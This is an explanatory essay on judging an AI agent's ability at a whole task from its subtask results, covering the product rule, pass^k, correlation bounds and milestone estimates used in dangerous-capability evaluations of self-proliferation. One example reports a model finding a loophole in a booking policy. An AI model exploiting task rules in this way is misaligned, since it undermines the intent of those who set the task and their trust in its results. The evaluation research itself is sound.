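# Judging whether an AI system can perform a composite task from its results on subtasks

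## The inference from parts to whole

A composite task requires several distinct pieces of work, called subtasks. Writing a large program and running a laboratory experiment are examples. Evaluators often want to know whether an AI system can complete a composite task, but attempting the whole task may take weeks, cost a lot, or be unsafe. They therefore test the system on the subtasks and infer from the results whether it could complete the whole. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents work through many steps and respond to the result of each one. The inference can be wrong because an agent may pass every subtask and still fail the composite task, or complete the composite task despite failing a subtask.

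Suppose a city wants to know whether a new bus lane has shortened journeys, and it asks an agent to find the relevant data, clean it, fit a statistical model and write a correct report. Evaluators have tested the agent on each stage separately, but never on the whole job. They gave it a description of a dataset to find, a messy file to clean, a clean table to model and a fitted model to write up. The agent succeeded in 80% of attempts on each test. The city, however, needs to know the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of attempts at the whole job, run without intervention, that end in a correct report.

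Real evaluations of data science have mostly resembled the four separate tests. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) found that benchmarks concentrated on isolated jobs, such as writing database queries or cleaning data, and neglected whole workflows. In *WebDS*, Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2025) objected that benchmarks tested web browsing and data analysis separately, although analysts routinely browse in order to analyse. They wrote 870 tasks that combined the two. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now long out of date, completed 13.2% of these tasks, compared with 81.1% of those in an earlier browsing benchmark. The new tasks also used different websites and data formats, so the drop does not measure how much combining browsing and analysis lowers performance. Still, the browsing score would have been a very poor forecast of the agent's performance on the whole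 job.

### Two inferences

The success inference is that an agent can do the whole task because it can do every part. For example, if it can find, clean and model the data and write up the results, it can produce the report. The failure inference is that an agent cannot do the whole task because it cannot do one part, such as cleaning the data. The success inference will tempt a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. A safety assessor may rely on the failure inference, for instance by concluding that a model cannot carry out a dangerous project because it fails at one necessary step.

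The success inference requires a complete list of subtasks. It also requires that the agent's inputs during the full run be like those in the tests. When the evaluators handed over a clean table, they created a prepared state, a starting point set up as if the agent had already done the earlier work. In the full run, the agent must model whatever table it has produced, including any mistakes. The transport assumption is that results from prepared states carry over to the states an agent reaches by itself, and the stage tests give no evidence for it. Finally, the stage success rates must be high enough that the combined rate is still adequate. The usual estimate of the combined rate multiplies them together (the product rule). A system that passes every part alone but fails the whole has a composition gap.

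Inferring that an agent will fail the whole task because it failed one part requires other assumptions. The failed part must be unavoidable. An agent that cannot clean the messy bus file might find a tidy version on another website. The full task must also offer no help that was missing from the isolated test. If the modelling software crashes because some dates are in the wrong format, the agent can use the crash to locate the problem and repair the file. It had no such feedback in the cleaning test, which did not include the modelling step.

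Inferring that a system will fail the whole task because it failed a part also requires a test that works. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, a score of 0% over many attempts by a leading model is most often a sign of a broken task. In one of its examples, the instructions ask for a script without giving a file path, but the grader looks for the script at one particular path. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off. The inference is strongest when the part is plainly necessary, the failures are many and varied, and someone has shown that the test can be passed.

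### What "can do" means

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, even with identical instructions. "The agent can clean this file" might therefore mean that it has done so once in many attempts, that it usually does, or that it nearly always does, and evaluators have a measure for each of these meanings.

Single-attempt success is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure consistency. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

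Take the cleaning stage, with p at 80%, and let k be 5. All five attempts fail with probability 0.2^5, or 0.00032, so at least one succeeds with probability 99.97%. All five succeed with probability 0.8^5, or 32.8%. The same agent, on the same file, scores 80%, almost 100% or about a third. (These sums multiply across repeated attempts at one piece of work. The product rule multiplies across the steps of a single attempt, and it needs assumptions of its own.)

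The formulas apply to repeated attempts at one task. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) stresses that this average hides how success varies from task to task. Suppose the 80% came from ten different files. The agent might clean each file in 80% of attempts, or it might always clean eight of them and never the other two.

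| | Every file: 80% | Eight files: always; two files: never |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in 5 | 32.8% | 80% |

Retrying helps the agent in the middle column but not the one on the right. To distinguish them, evaluators have to run each agent on each task several times, calculate pass^k for each task, and then average the results. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With eight successes in ten attempts and k at 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

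The differences are large in practice. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with freely available weights, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, succeeded in 51.70% of attempts, and solved 10.93% of the tasks all 20 times. Whether the model counts as able to do this work depends almost entirely on which of these measures is used. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and solved 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 3 tasks in 10,000 all 20 times, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks it solves almost every time. Kimi-K3 trailed Opus 5 by nine percentage points in the share of attempts that succeeded and by thirty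 in the share of tasks solved all 20 times.

An evaluator also cannot assume that consistency rises with average success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had come with only small gains in reliability. Besides repeatability, their reliability index includes robustness to changes such as a reworded instruction, and whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

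Both inferences fail when "can do" means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion. Suppose the evaluators had let the agent try each stage five times and recorded a pass if any attempt worked. The agent would look nearly perfect on all four stages. In a full run, though, nobody picks out the good attempt at each stage, so the agent carries forward whichever table it happened to make. Inferring failure on the whole task from failure on one stage can be wrong for the opposite reason, because an agent that fails a stage in one attempt may well succeed in one of fifty. One success is enough for some purposes, such as breaking into a network, where the attacker can keep trying. Bank customers who ask for a refund, however, each expect it to work the first time.

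### Why evaluators test parts

Cost is the most obvious reason to infer from subtasks instead of testing the whole task, though it matters less for a short job like the bus-lane report than for a month of engineering. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had seven models carry out small projects much like that report, from choosing a dataset to writing the paper. Five projects by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $4.75, an average of $0.95 each. Grading was more expensive, at about $1.50 a project ($58.87 for an automated grader to mark 40 projects three times each). Before the researchers could rely on the grader, two people also had to mark 40 student projects by hand.

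Full success may also be too rare to measure. If an agent completes a task once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts will produce no success about 90% of the time, and evaluators will be unable to distinguish it from an agent that never succeeds. Agents succeed at subtasks more often, which gives evaluators successes to count. Other tasks are too dangerous to test in full. Evaluators cannot let an agent try to shut down a real hospital's computers, for example. A replica network is safer, but like a subtask it is a substitute, and results from it also have to carry over to the real task.

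The remaining reason is diagnosis, and it would hold even if full attempts were free and harmless. One cannot tell from a failed bus-lane report which stage went wrong. *KRAMABENCH* (Lai et al.) tested systems on questions that had to be answered from a large collection of raw files, and the best system answered 55% correctly. Even when the systems were given the right files, the best result was only 62%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay after the search, which could not be inferred from the 55% alone.

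### Functionality benchmarks and task benchmarks

Roboticists have had separate names for the two kinds of test for more than a decade. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in an OECD volume, Avrin defines a functionality as a self-contained unit of capability that is too low-level to be useful by itself. An example is self-localisation, a robot's ability to work out where it is, which most applications need but nobody wants for its own sake. A task accomplishes a goal that is useful on its own, such as finding an object and fetching it. A functionality benchmark tests one functionality while involving the rest of the robot as little as possible. A task benchmark sets the goal, leaves the means open and tests the whole robot. The bus-lane stages don't quite fit the definition of a functionality, since a city might pay for a clean dataset alone, but the stage tests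 serve as functionality benchmarks.

*Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) describes how RoCKIn, a European robot competition, used both task benchmarks and functionality benchmarks in Toulouse in 2014. In one task benchmark, a robot had to enter a room when "Granny Annie" called, understand her commands, operate the devices she named, find the objects she wanted and bring them to her. The matching functionality benchmark for object perception was much narrower. The robot had to identify ten objects on a flat table at a known position. The best team classified 90% correctly, but this was its best score from up to four runs. Taking the best run suits a contest, but it is closer to pass@k than to how well the robot would usually perform in someone's home.

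The organisers isolated functions in this way because an older competition, RoboCup@Home, had mixed them. Amigoni and colleagues explain that its teams averaged below 50% on navigation, even though their robots could navigate, because part of the navigation score became available only after a robot had completed some other task. An observer who applied the failure inference to that score would have blamed the wrong component. RoCKIn removed the problem by putting robots in place before the perception test began. This is another prepared state with the usual limitation, since the test no longer covers whether a robot that drives itself to the table stops somewhere with a decent view.

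Avrin notes that good components do not guarantee a good robot, because performance also depends heavily on how the components are integrated, which component tests do not examine. Elliott, in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, the chapter that draws the OECD volume together, says a system may fail because one of its capabilities is inadequate or because they are poorly integrated. For example, the bus-lane agent might record missing journey times as 0 when cleaning the data and say so in a note, then fit the model without consulting the note, treating those zeros as real journey times. The cleaning and the modelling would each pass their own tests. Both chapters conclude that evaluators need benchmarks for the components and for the integrated system. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) similarly recommends that robots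 that run on large AI models be tested layer by layer first, then as an integrated system.

### Who chooses the parts

The same task can be divided into subtasks in different ways. The bus-lane job has four stages because its inventor chose four. Hsu and colleagues divide similar work into three (gathering information, analysing it, and an optional action such as posting a recommendation), while Hughes and Alexander use nine, with separate steps for software requirements and references. Even a single functionality can be divided further. In one run of RoCKIn's speech test, the strongest team's robot recognised the action in 76% of commands but the arguments, meaning which object or which room, in only 28%. A robot can therefore recognise that it must fetch something without recognising what to fetch.

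A list of subtasks can leave out work, most likely the work that connects the stages, such as planning, deciding what to do next and combining the results. Hughes and Alexander openly report doing some of this work for the models they tested. They adapted their projects from a university assignment in which students could choose any dataset on Toronto's open data site. The models often chose badly and then could not continue, so the researchers offered them three datasets. The models also tended to get stuck on one component and never return a complete project, so the researchers gave them the nine steps one at a time, each with the relevant part of the marking scheme. When a script failed, the pipeline sent the error message back and asked again. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 85% of the available marks, above the 80% students need for an A−. The researchers say a stricter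 evaluation would not separate the project into steps. Newer models may not need this support, but Claude Opus 4.6 had it when it earned the 85%. A paper can also earn 85% of the marks even if its central finding is wrong.

Lists of subtasks also seldom include recovery from errors. When Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their most visible symptom, 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's fell into a broad category of tool problems. The category included failing to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and carrying on as though the action had worked. An evaluator who tested each tool separately, with valid inputs and a working database, would not see these failures. Adding "planning" or "recovery" to the list helps somewhat, but the evaluator must then think of a fault in advance and prepare a state that contains it. In the full bus-lane job, the agent would first have to notice that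 a travel time of zero for a bus crossing the city is a fault.

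## What subtask success rates imply mathematically

The bus-lane agent succeeded in 80% of tests at each of its four stages. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimated end-to-end success rate of 41%. That estimate can be badly wrong even if all four measurements are exact. If the whole job succeeds exactly when every stage does, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how often failures at different stages occur in the same runs.

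### The product rule

The chance that two steps both go right is the chance that the first goes right, times the chance that the second goes right given that the first did. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Let R be the chance that all n steps go right, and let q_k be the chance that step k goes right given that all earlier steps did. The chain rule of probability gives

R = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

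Suppose that a system finds the right data in 800 of 1,000 full runs. If it cleans the data correctly in 80% of those 800, 640 runs are still correct. If the modelling and the writing each succeed in 80% of the runs that reach them without an error, 512 runs are correct after the modelling and about 410 after the writing. Each rate applies only to runs that have gone right so far, so multiplying the rates is valid however the steps depend on one another.

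Independence matters when an evaluator replaces q_k with p_k, the share of all runs in which step k goes right, whatever happened earlier. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that the product of these overall rates can be higher or lower than the true value. Suppose an agent gets step one right in 80% of runs, and gets step two right in 95% of runs after a correct first step but only 20% after a wrong one. Its overall rate on step two is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80%. The product of the overall rates is therefore 64%, but the true end-to-end rate is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. The product is too low here, although one might expect the spread of early errors to make it too high. Those errors also lower the overall rate for step two, so the product counts them twice.

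An evaluator who tested step two from a correct prepared state would measure close to the 95% and get the right answer without assuming independence. That evaluator would rely instead on the transport assumption, which can fail if the prepared states are easier to work from than the correct states the agent reaches itself.

Both versions of the calculation also assume that the whole task succeeds exactly when every step does. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this assumption and independence as separate premises in its proof that the probability of success decays exponentially with the number of steps. The assumption fails when an agent repairs a mistake or makes one that doesn't affect the final result.

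If every step has the same conditional success rate p, the product is p^n:

| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The per-step success rate needed to reach a target over n steps is the nth root of the target. For 90% success over 100 steps, that is 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. Differences that seem negligible on a single step therefore matter a great deal over a long task. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues that better models alone will not make long business workflows dependable, since even at 99.9% per step, almost one in ten 100-step workflows would go unfinished. This conclusion assumes that an error at any step makes the whole workflow fail. When errors are rare, halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent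 can complete at a given overall success rate.

Engineers used this rule long before anyone applied it to language models. For a series system, which fails whenever any one component fails, they multiply the component reliabilities to get the reliability of the whole. This is known as Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. Two components with reliabilities of 95% and 80% make a system with a reliability of 76%, lower than either component's. The law requires components to fail independently, which is a reasonable approximation for unrelated parts from different factories but harder to defend for an agent, where one model usually performs every step. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the same formula for agent workflows and warns that independence is "often false", because the components share models, data and infrastructure.

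### What remains without independence

Without independence, the overall rates still limit what R can be. The whole task cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, so R is at most the lowest p_k. For the lower limit, count failures. The share of runs with at least one failed step cannot exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates, and it equals that sum when no two failures fall in the same run. R is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, which is the same as the sum of the success rates minus (n − 1). If this number is negative, the lower limit is zero:

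max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n).

If a task has four steps, each with a 90% success rate, then each step fails in ten of 100 runs. If all four steps fail in the same ten runs, 90 runs succeed. If no two steps fail in the same run, 60 succeed. The end-to-end success rate can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the product of the four success rates, 66%, is near the bottom of that range.

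With more steps, the limits can become too wide to be useful. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. With 100 steps at 99.9%, though, it must be between 90% and 99.9%, because the failure rates sum to only 10%. An evaluator who can show that the failure rates have a small sum can mostly ignore dependence between the steps.

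For two steps, the correlation ρ between their successes fixes the answer. Lin and colleagues give the formula

R = p_1p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1)) × √(p_2(1 − p_2)).

If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, the end-to-end success rate R is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between success on the two steps. A correlation of 0.5 raises R from 81% to 85.5%. For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine R.

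Success at different stages can easily be positively correlated. Suppose half of all cities publish tidy data, on which the bus-lane agent never fails, and the other half publish messy data, on which it succeeds at each stage 60% of the time. Its average success rate is still 80% at every stage. Even if the stages are independent within each city, the end-to-end rate is the average of 100% and 0.6^4, which is 56%, rather than the 41% obtained from 0.8^4. Correlation can also come from the agent's own state. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes errors as positively correlated across steps because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

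Direct measurements are scarce. Lin and colleagues ran two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts by typing commands, for up to 50 steps. Both models were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at every earlier one, and the product of overall step success rates underestimated the chance of succeeding at every step for all run lengths beyond a few steps. In a separate experiment with chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the evidence there was weak. So the product of overall rates from full runs is probably often too low, but this may not hold for other agents and tasks.

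The gap also tends to grow as clean runs become rare. Lin and colleagues show that

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1)) / R_(k−1)),

where R_(k−1) is the chance that all steps before step k went right, and ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and that clean record. Take a step with an overall rate of 90% and a correlation of only 0.1. If 90% of runs are still clean, the conditional rate is 91%. If only 36% are, it is 94%.

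Subtask successes can also be negatively correlated. For example, an agent with a fixed time limit may clean the data so thoroughly that it has no time left to fit the model, which makes it more likely to fit the model successfully in runs where it rushes the cleaning.

Some of this dependence comes from how the evaluator defines a correct step. Suppose the agent removes every faulty row but also deletes the dates, which the cleaning test does not check. The cleaning step passes, but the modelling step is bound to fail. The evaluator could instead count a step as correct only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that the step success rates then multiply to the end-to-end rate by construction. But evaluators usually cannot observe, halfway through a task, whether success is still possible.

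### Random failures and fixed gaps

A benchmark average of 90% on subtasks is as ambiguous as the 80% on ten messy files. The agent may have random failures, with a 90% chance of success on each item, or it may have fixed gaps, so that it always succeeds on 90% of the items and always fails on the rest.

If each composite task consists of ten subtasks drawn at random from a large pool of such items, the agent with random failures completes each task with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The agent with fixed gaps completes a task only if it can do all ten subtasks, and the probability of drawing ten such subtasks is also 0.9^10. Both agents average 35%, and an evaluator who ran each task once could not tell them apart.

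If each agent attempts every task five times, however, the one with random failures completes 88% of the tasks at least once, while the other still completes 35%. More attempts help the first agent if someone can recognise a good result. The second needs new training, a new tool or a person to take over the parts it cannot do.

The 35% figure for fixed gaps also assumes that the gaps are scattered at random across tasks. If the missing abilities all belong to one subject, and each task stays within a single subject, the agent fails only tasks in that subject. In the extreme case, where it can do none of the subtasks in that subject, it still completes 90% of the tasks overall. An evaluator can't detect this from subtask scores without also tracking which subtasks occur together.

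The simplest way to tell random failures from fixed gaps is to rerun the failed subtasks. Of 100 subtasks, each agent fails about ten on the first attempt. On a second attempt, the agent with random failures should pass about nine of those ten, and the agent with fixed gaps should pass none. Real agents usually fall between the two, always passing some subtasks, never passing others and passing many only some of the time. For example, on 78% of Li and colleagues' business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in some of its 20 runs and failed in others, so most of the tasks it failed at least once were not fixed gaps.

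Milletarì and Kundu put this comparison on a statistical footing by separating variation between runs of the same item from variation between items. Let ρ_i now be the success probability on item i, and let μ be its average over all items. For results scored as pass or fail,

μ(1 − μ) = average of ρ_i(1 − ρ_i) + variance of ρ_i.

The first term on the right measures randomness within items, and the second measures differences between them. When μ is 90%, the left side is 0.09, all of which is in the first term for the agent with random failures and in the second for the agent with fixed gaps. With one run per item, an evaluator can estimate only μ, and therefore the total but not how it divides between the two terms. The evaluator can estimate that division by running each item repeatedly and allowing for the chance variation in each item's observed score.

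Milletarì and Kundu showed why the split matters by comparing Qwen3.8-27B's results on those same business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Its average success rate on banking support rose from 48% to 62%, but the share of all the tasks that it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

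A finite number of runs cannot prove that an agent will always fail an item or always solve it. An agent with a 10% chance of solving an item will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu warn that when every run fails or every run succeeds, the usual formula for the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) gives zero, which can be mistaken for certainty.

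### Sampling error

A small uncertainty about the success rate of each step can make the estimate for the whole task very uncertain. Suppose an evaluator observes 95 successes in 100 tests and applies that one rate to all 20 steps of a task. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 36%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the per-step rate runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. Raising both ends to the 20th power gives a range of 9% to 65% for the whole task.

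A perfect test record also leaves uncertainty. Suppose the agent passes ten of ten tests at each of 20 steps. The 95% lower limit for each step is the success rate p at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of passing all ten tests. Solving p^10 = 0.05 gives 74%. Multiplying the 20 limits gives (0.05^(1/10))^20, which is 0.05^2, or 0.25%. By this calculation, 200 passes out of 200 would rule out only success rates below 0.25% on the full task.

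The calculation is far too pessimistic, because it puts all 20 steps at their lower limits simultaneously. If every step really had a 74% success rate, the chance of 200 straight passes would be 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26. The evaluator needs a limit for the product itself. With independent tests, the chance of a perfect record is

p_1^10 × p_2^10 × … × p_20^10 = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_20)^10.

The expression in brackets is the product of the step rates, P, so the chance of a perfect record is P^10. If P were below 74%, that chance would be less than 5%, so the joint 95% lower limit for P is 74%. This is also the limit for one step, and the limit that ten successful full runs would give. We can string together the first test of each step into an imaginary full run, the second tests into another, and so on, which gives ten imaginary runs that all succeed.

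The 74% rests on several assumptions:

- The tests must be independent, and each step's success rate must stay the same throughout its ten tests.
- The formula covers only a record without failures. If some steps have more tests than others, the smallest number of tests at any step replaces the ten.
- The limit applies to P. Treating it as a limit on end-to-end success also requires the product rule to hold with the rates that the tests measured.

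Repeated runs of one item can easily violate the first assumption if the evaluator wants to generalise to other items. Ten passes on the same messy file are weak evidence of how the system will do on a different file. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but allowing for differences between tasks raised it to 7.3. More runs of the same 20 tasks would not remove the uncertainty about tasks outside the sample.

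If no test fails, testing the parts also takes as much work as testing the whole. To raise the joint lower limit to 90%, the agent must pass 29 tests at every step, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. For a 20-step task, that is 580 tests. Completing 29 full runs involves the same number of steps and would establish the same limit without the transport assumption. So subtask tests are worthwhile only if they take fewer resources per step, are safer or reveal more about what went wrong.

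Estimating the step success rates from full runs removes the need for prepared states, but it leaves little evidence about the later steps. In a 20-step task where each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, only about 38 of 100 runs will still be correct when they reach the last step, so that step's conditional success rate has to be estimated from those runs alone.

### LeCun's compounding argument

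The best-known use of the product rule in AI was an argument against language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, assumed that every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

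The Harvard slide omits the assumption that errors are independent, but PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes another set of slides that includes it. LeCun called it "a very strong assumption" in an interview, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three premises: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them.

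Independence is the least important of the three assumptions. By the chain rule, if the chance of a fatal error is at least e at every token, given that the text has been correct so far, then the chance of success over n tokens cannot exceed (1 − e)^n, however the errors depend on one another. The argument does require that the chance of error not fall towards zero as the text grows, and that every error counted in e be fatal.

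That last premise drew the most criticism in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. One commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer. Another participant replied that long outputs may still drift away from the kind of text the model was trained on. In one example from the discussion, a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that a player has lost a queen, then bases its later moves on that mistake. Such drift is a reason to expect more errors in long outputs, but it does not show that those errors are permanent.

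Whether the formula applies therefore depends on what e measures. If e is the chance of any mistake, it may be fairly large, but (1 − e)^n is the wrong formula because many mistakes can be repaired. If e is the chance that a token makes a correct answer permanently unreachable, the formula is sound, but e may be tiny. Miranda calculates that the chance of success falls to one half after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%. At one in a million, the same calculation gives almost 700,000 tokens. The argument supplies no value for e, so it isn't enough by itself to predict the length at which language models should fail. Miranda proposes to settle the matter by comparing how well (1 − e)^n and a model that allows recovery fit the success rates of real systems at different lengths.

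## Estimating rare success from milestones, and tests of the method

Evaluators can fit a formula like LeCun's to real results only if some full attempts succeed. On hard or dangerous tasks, often none do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating an agent's success rate in such cases by applying the product rule to results from prepared states.

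### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues used the method to test for self-proliferation, meaning the skills an AI system would need to obtain resources and run its own infrastructure. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an openly available version of their tests, contains ten tasks, including setting up an email account, creating a Bitcoin wallet and implementing a research paper. The procedure is:

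1. Run the agent on the full task several times. If any run succeeds, use the share of successful runs as the estimate.
2. If every run fails, split the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. For the Bitcoin wallet, these were downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address.
3. For each milestone, run the agent ten times from a prepared state. Phuong and colleagues built these states from human-written solutions.
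4. Combine the milestone success rates into an estimate for one full attempt.

For step 4, Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation instead of multiplying the observed rates, because a single milestone with no passes would make that product zero, which ten failures cannot justify. The calculation starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s passes in n runs, the updated distribution for a milestone's success rate is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), which has a mean of (s + 1)/(n + 2). To get an upper bound for the whole task, one can draw a rate at random from each milestone's distribution, multiply the rates, and repeat many times. The bound is the value that 97.5% of the products fall below.

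"Implement paper" had four milestones. Two models that are now long out of date, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, failed all ten runs at every one. The mean for each milestone is therefore 1/12, and the product of the four means is 1 in 20,736. As Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the reported upper bound was below 1 in 2,700. (The bound concerns a single attempt; they also recalculated what the same record implies for many attempts.)

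Ten failed runs of the full task, with the same prior, would give an upper bound of only 28%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 2,700 would take almost 10,000 failed runs of the full task, whereas the milestone method needed 40 short runs. The milestone method needs fewer runs because it multiplies probabilities across milestones, so its bound is only as reliable as the assumptions that justify doing so.

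The prior also has more influence when there are more milestones. Its mean is 1/2 for each milestone, so before any test the estimated chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 16 with four milestones and 1 in 1,024 with ten. Dividing a task more finely therefore lowers the initial estimate. This effect is still considerable with ten runs per milestone, but usually small with 100.

### Expert best-of-N

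For milestones that the agent failed in all ten runs, Phuong and colleagues added a fallback called expert best-of-N. At every step, the agent generates 16 possible next actions, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent takes it.

The method then lowers the agent's estimated success rate to account for the expert's help. A pick at rank i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and 1/272 for the sixteenth. These factors form a probability distribution, since they would sum to 1 over an infinite list.

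If the expert picks the first option ten times in a row, the estimate is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, even when the agent would have completed the task every time without help. This happens because the method assigns a probability of 1/2 to the first position on the list in advance, while the probability that the agent's own choice would have worked may be close to 1. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged.

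An easy task with many steps can therefore require as many bits as a hard task with few, so no formula can convert bits into success rates. The factor can also be too high at a particular step. If only one action in a hundred would help, but it appears among the 16 and ranks first, the factor is still 1/2. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* presents the bits more modestly, as a way to distinguish agents that are close to having a capability from those that are far from it.

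For cases where even expert guidance failed, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce the exact text of a human-written solution. This gives only a lower limit on the success rate, and it may be far below the true rate because it ignores every other way of solving the task.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the accuracy of these estimates on tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They wrote ten short tasks, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. In one, the agent had to follow a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. The agents used GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, and the researchers ran each full task and each milestone 100 times.

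They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Under final-answer grading, only the last submission counted.

| Task | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate (upper bound) | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
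| Three scripts on the Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 67% (75%) | 14% |
| Folder puzzles | 46% | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 46% | 58% | 44% | 3% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method worked well. The measured success rate exceeded the 97.5% bound for only one task, in which the agent had to modify and rerun a program. That miss may be due to chance, because the measured rate of 1% came from one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were at the bound of 0.3%, 100 runs would produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

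When only the final answer counted, all ten milestone estimates were too low, and seven of the ten measured rates were above the bound. Chance could explain some of the seven, such as the Collatz task, where the measured rate was less than one percentage point above the bound. But chance cannot plausibly explain the folder puzzles or the freon task, where the measured rates were 31 and 26 points above their bounds.

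Expert best-of-N did much worse. In the doubling task, where the agent submitted 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, it succeeded in 96% of full runs. The estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first-place picks would give (1 in 256). The researchers made only three guided runs per task and left failed ones out of the average. Leaving out failures can only raise an estimate, so it doesn't explain why the estimates were so low.

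These results support the product rule when the milestones are compulsory and success is fairly common. But nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about estimates as low as 1 in 2,700. Højmark and colleagues also started each later stage from a randomly chosen one of the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage, whereas Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions.

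### Successes that bypass the milestones

The milestone method underestimated success because agents reached correct answers without passing every milestone in order. The full success rate is the sum of two parts:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone, in order) + P(success in any other way).

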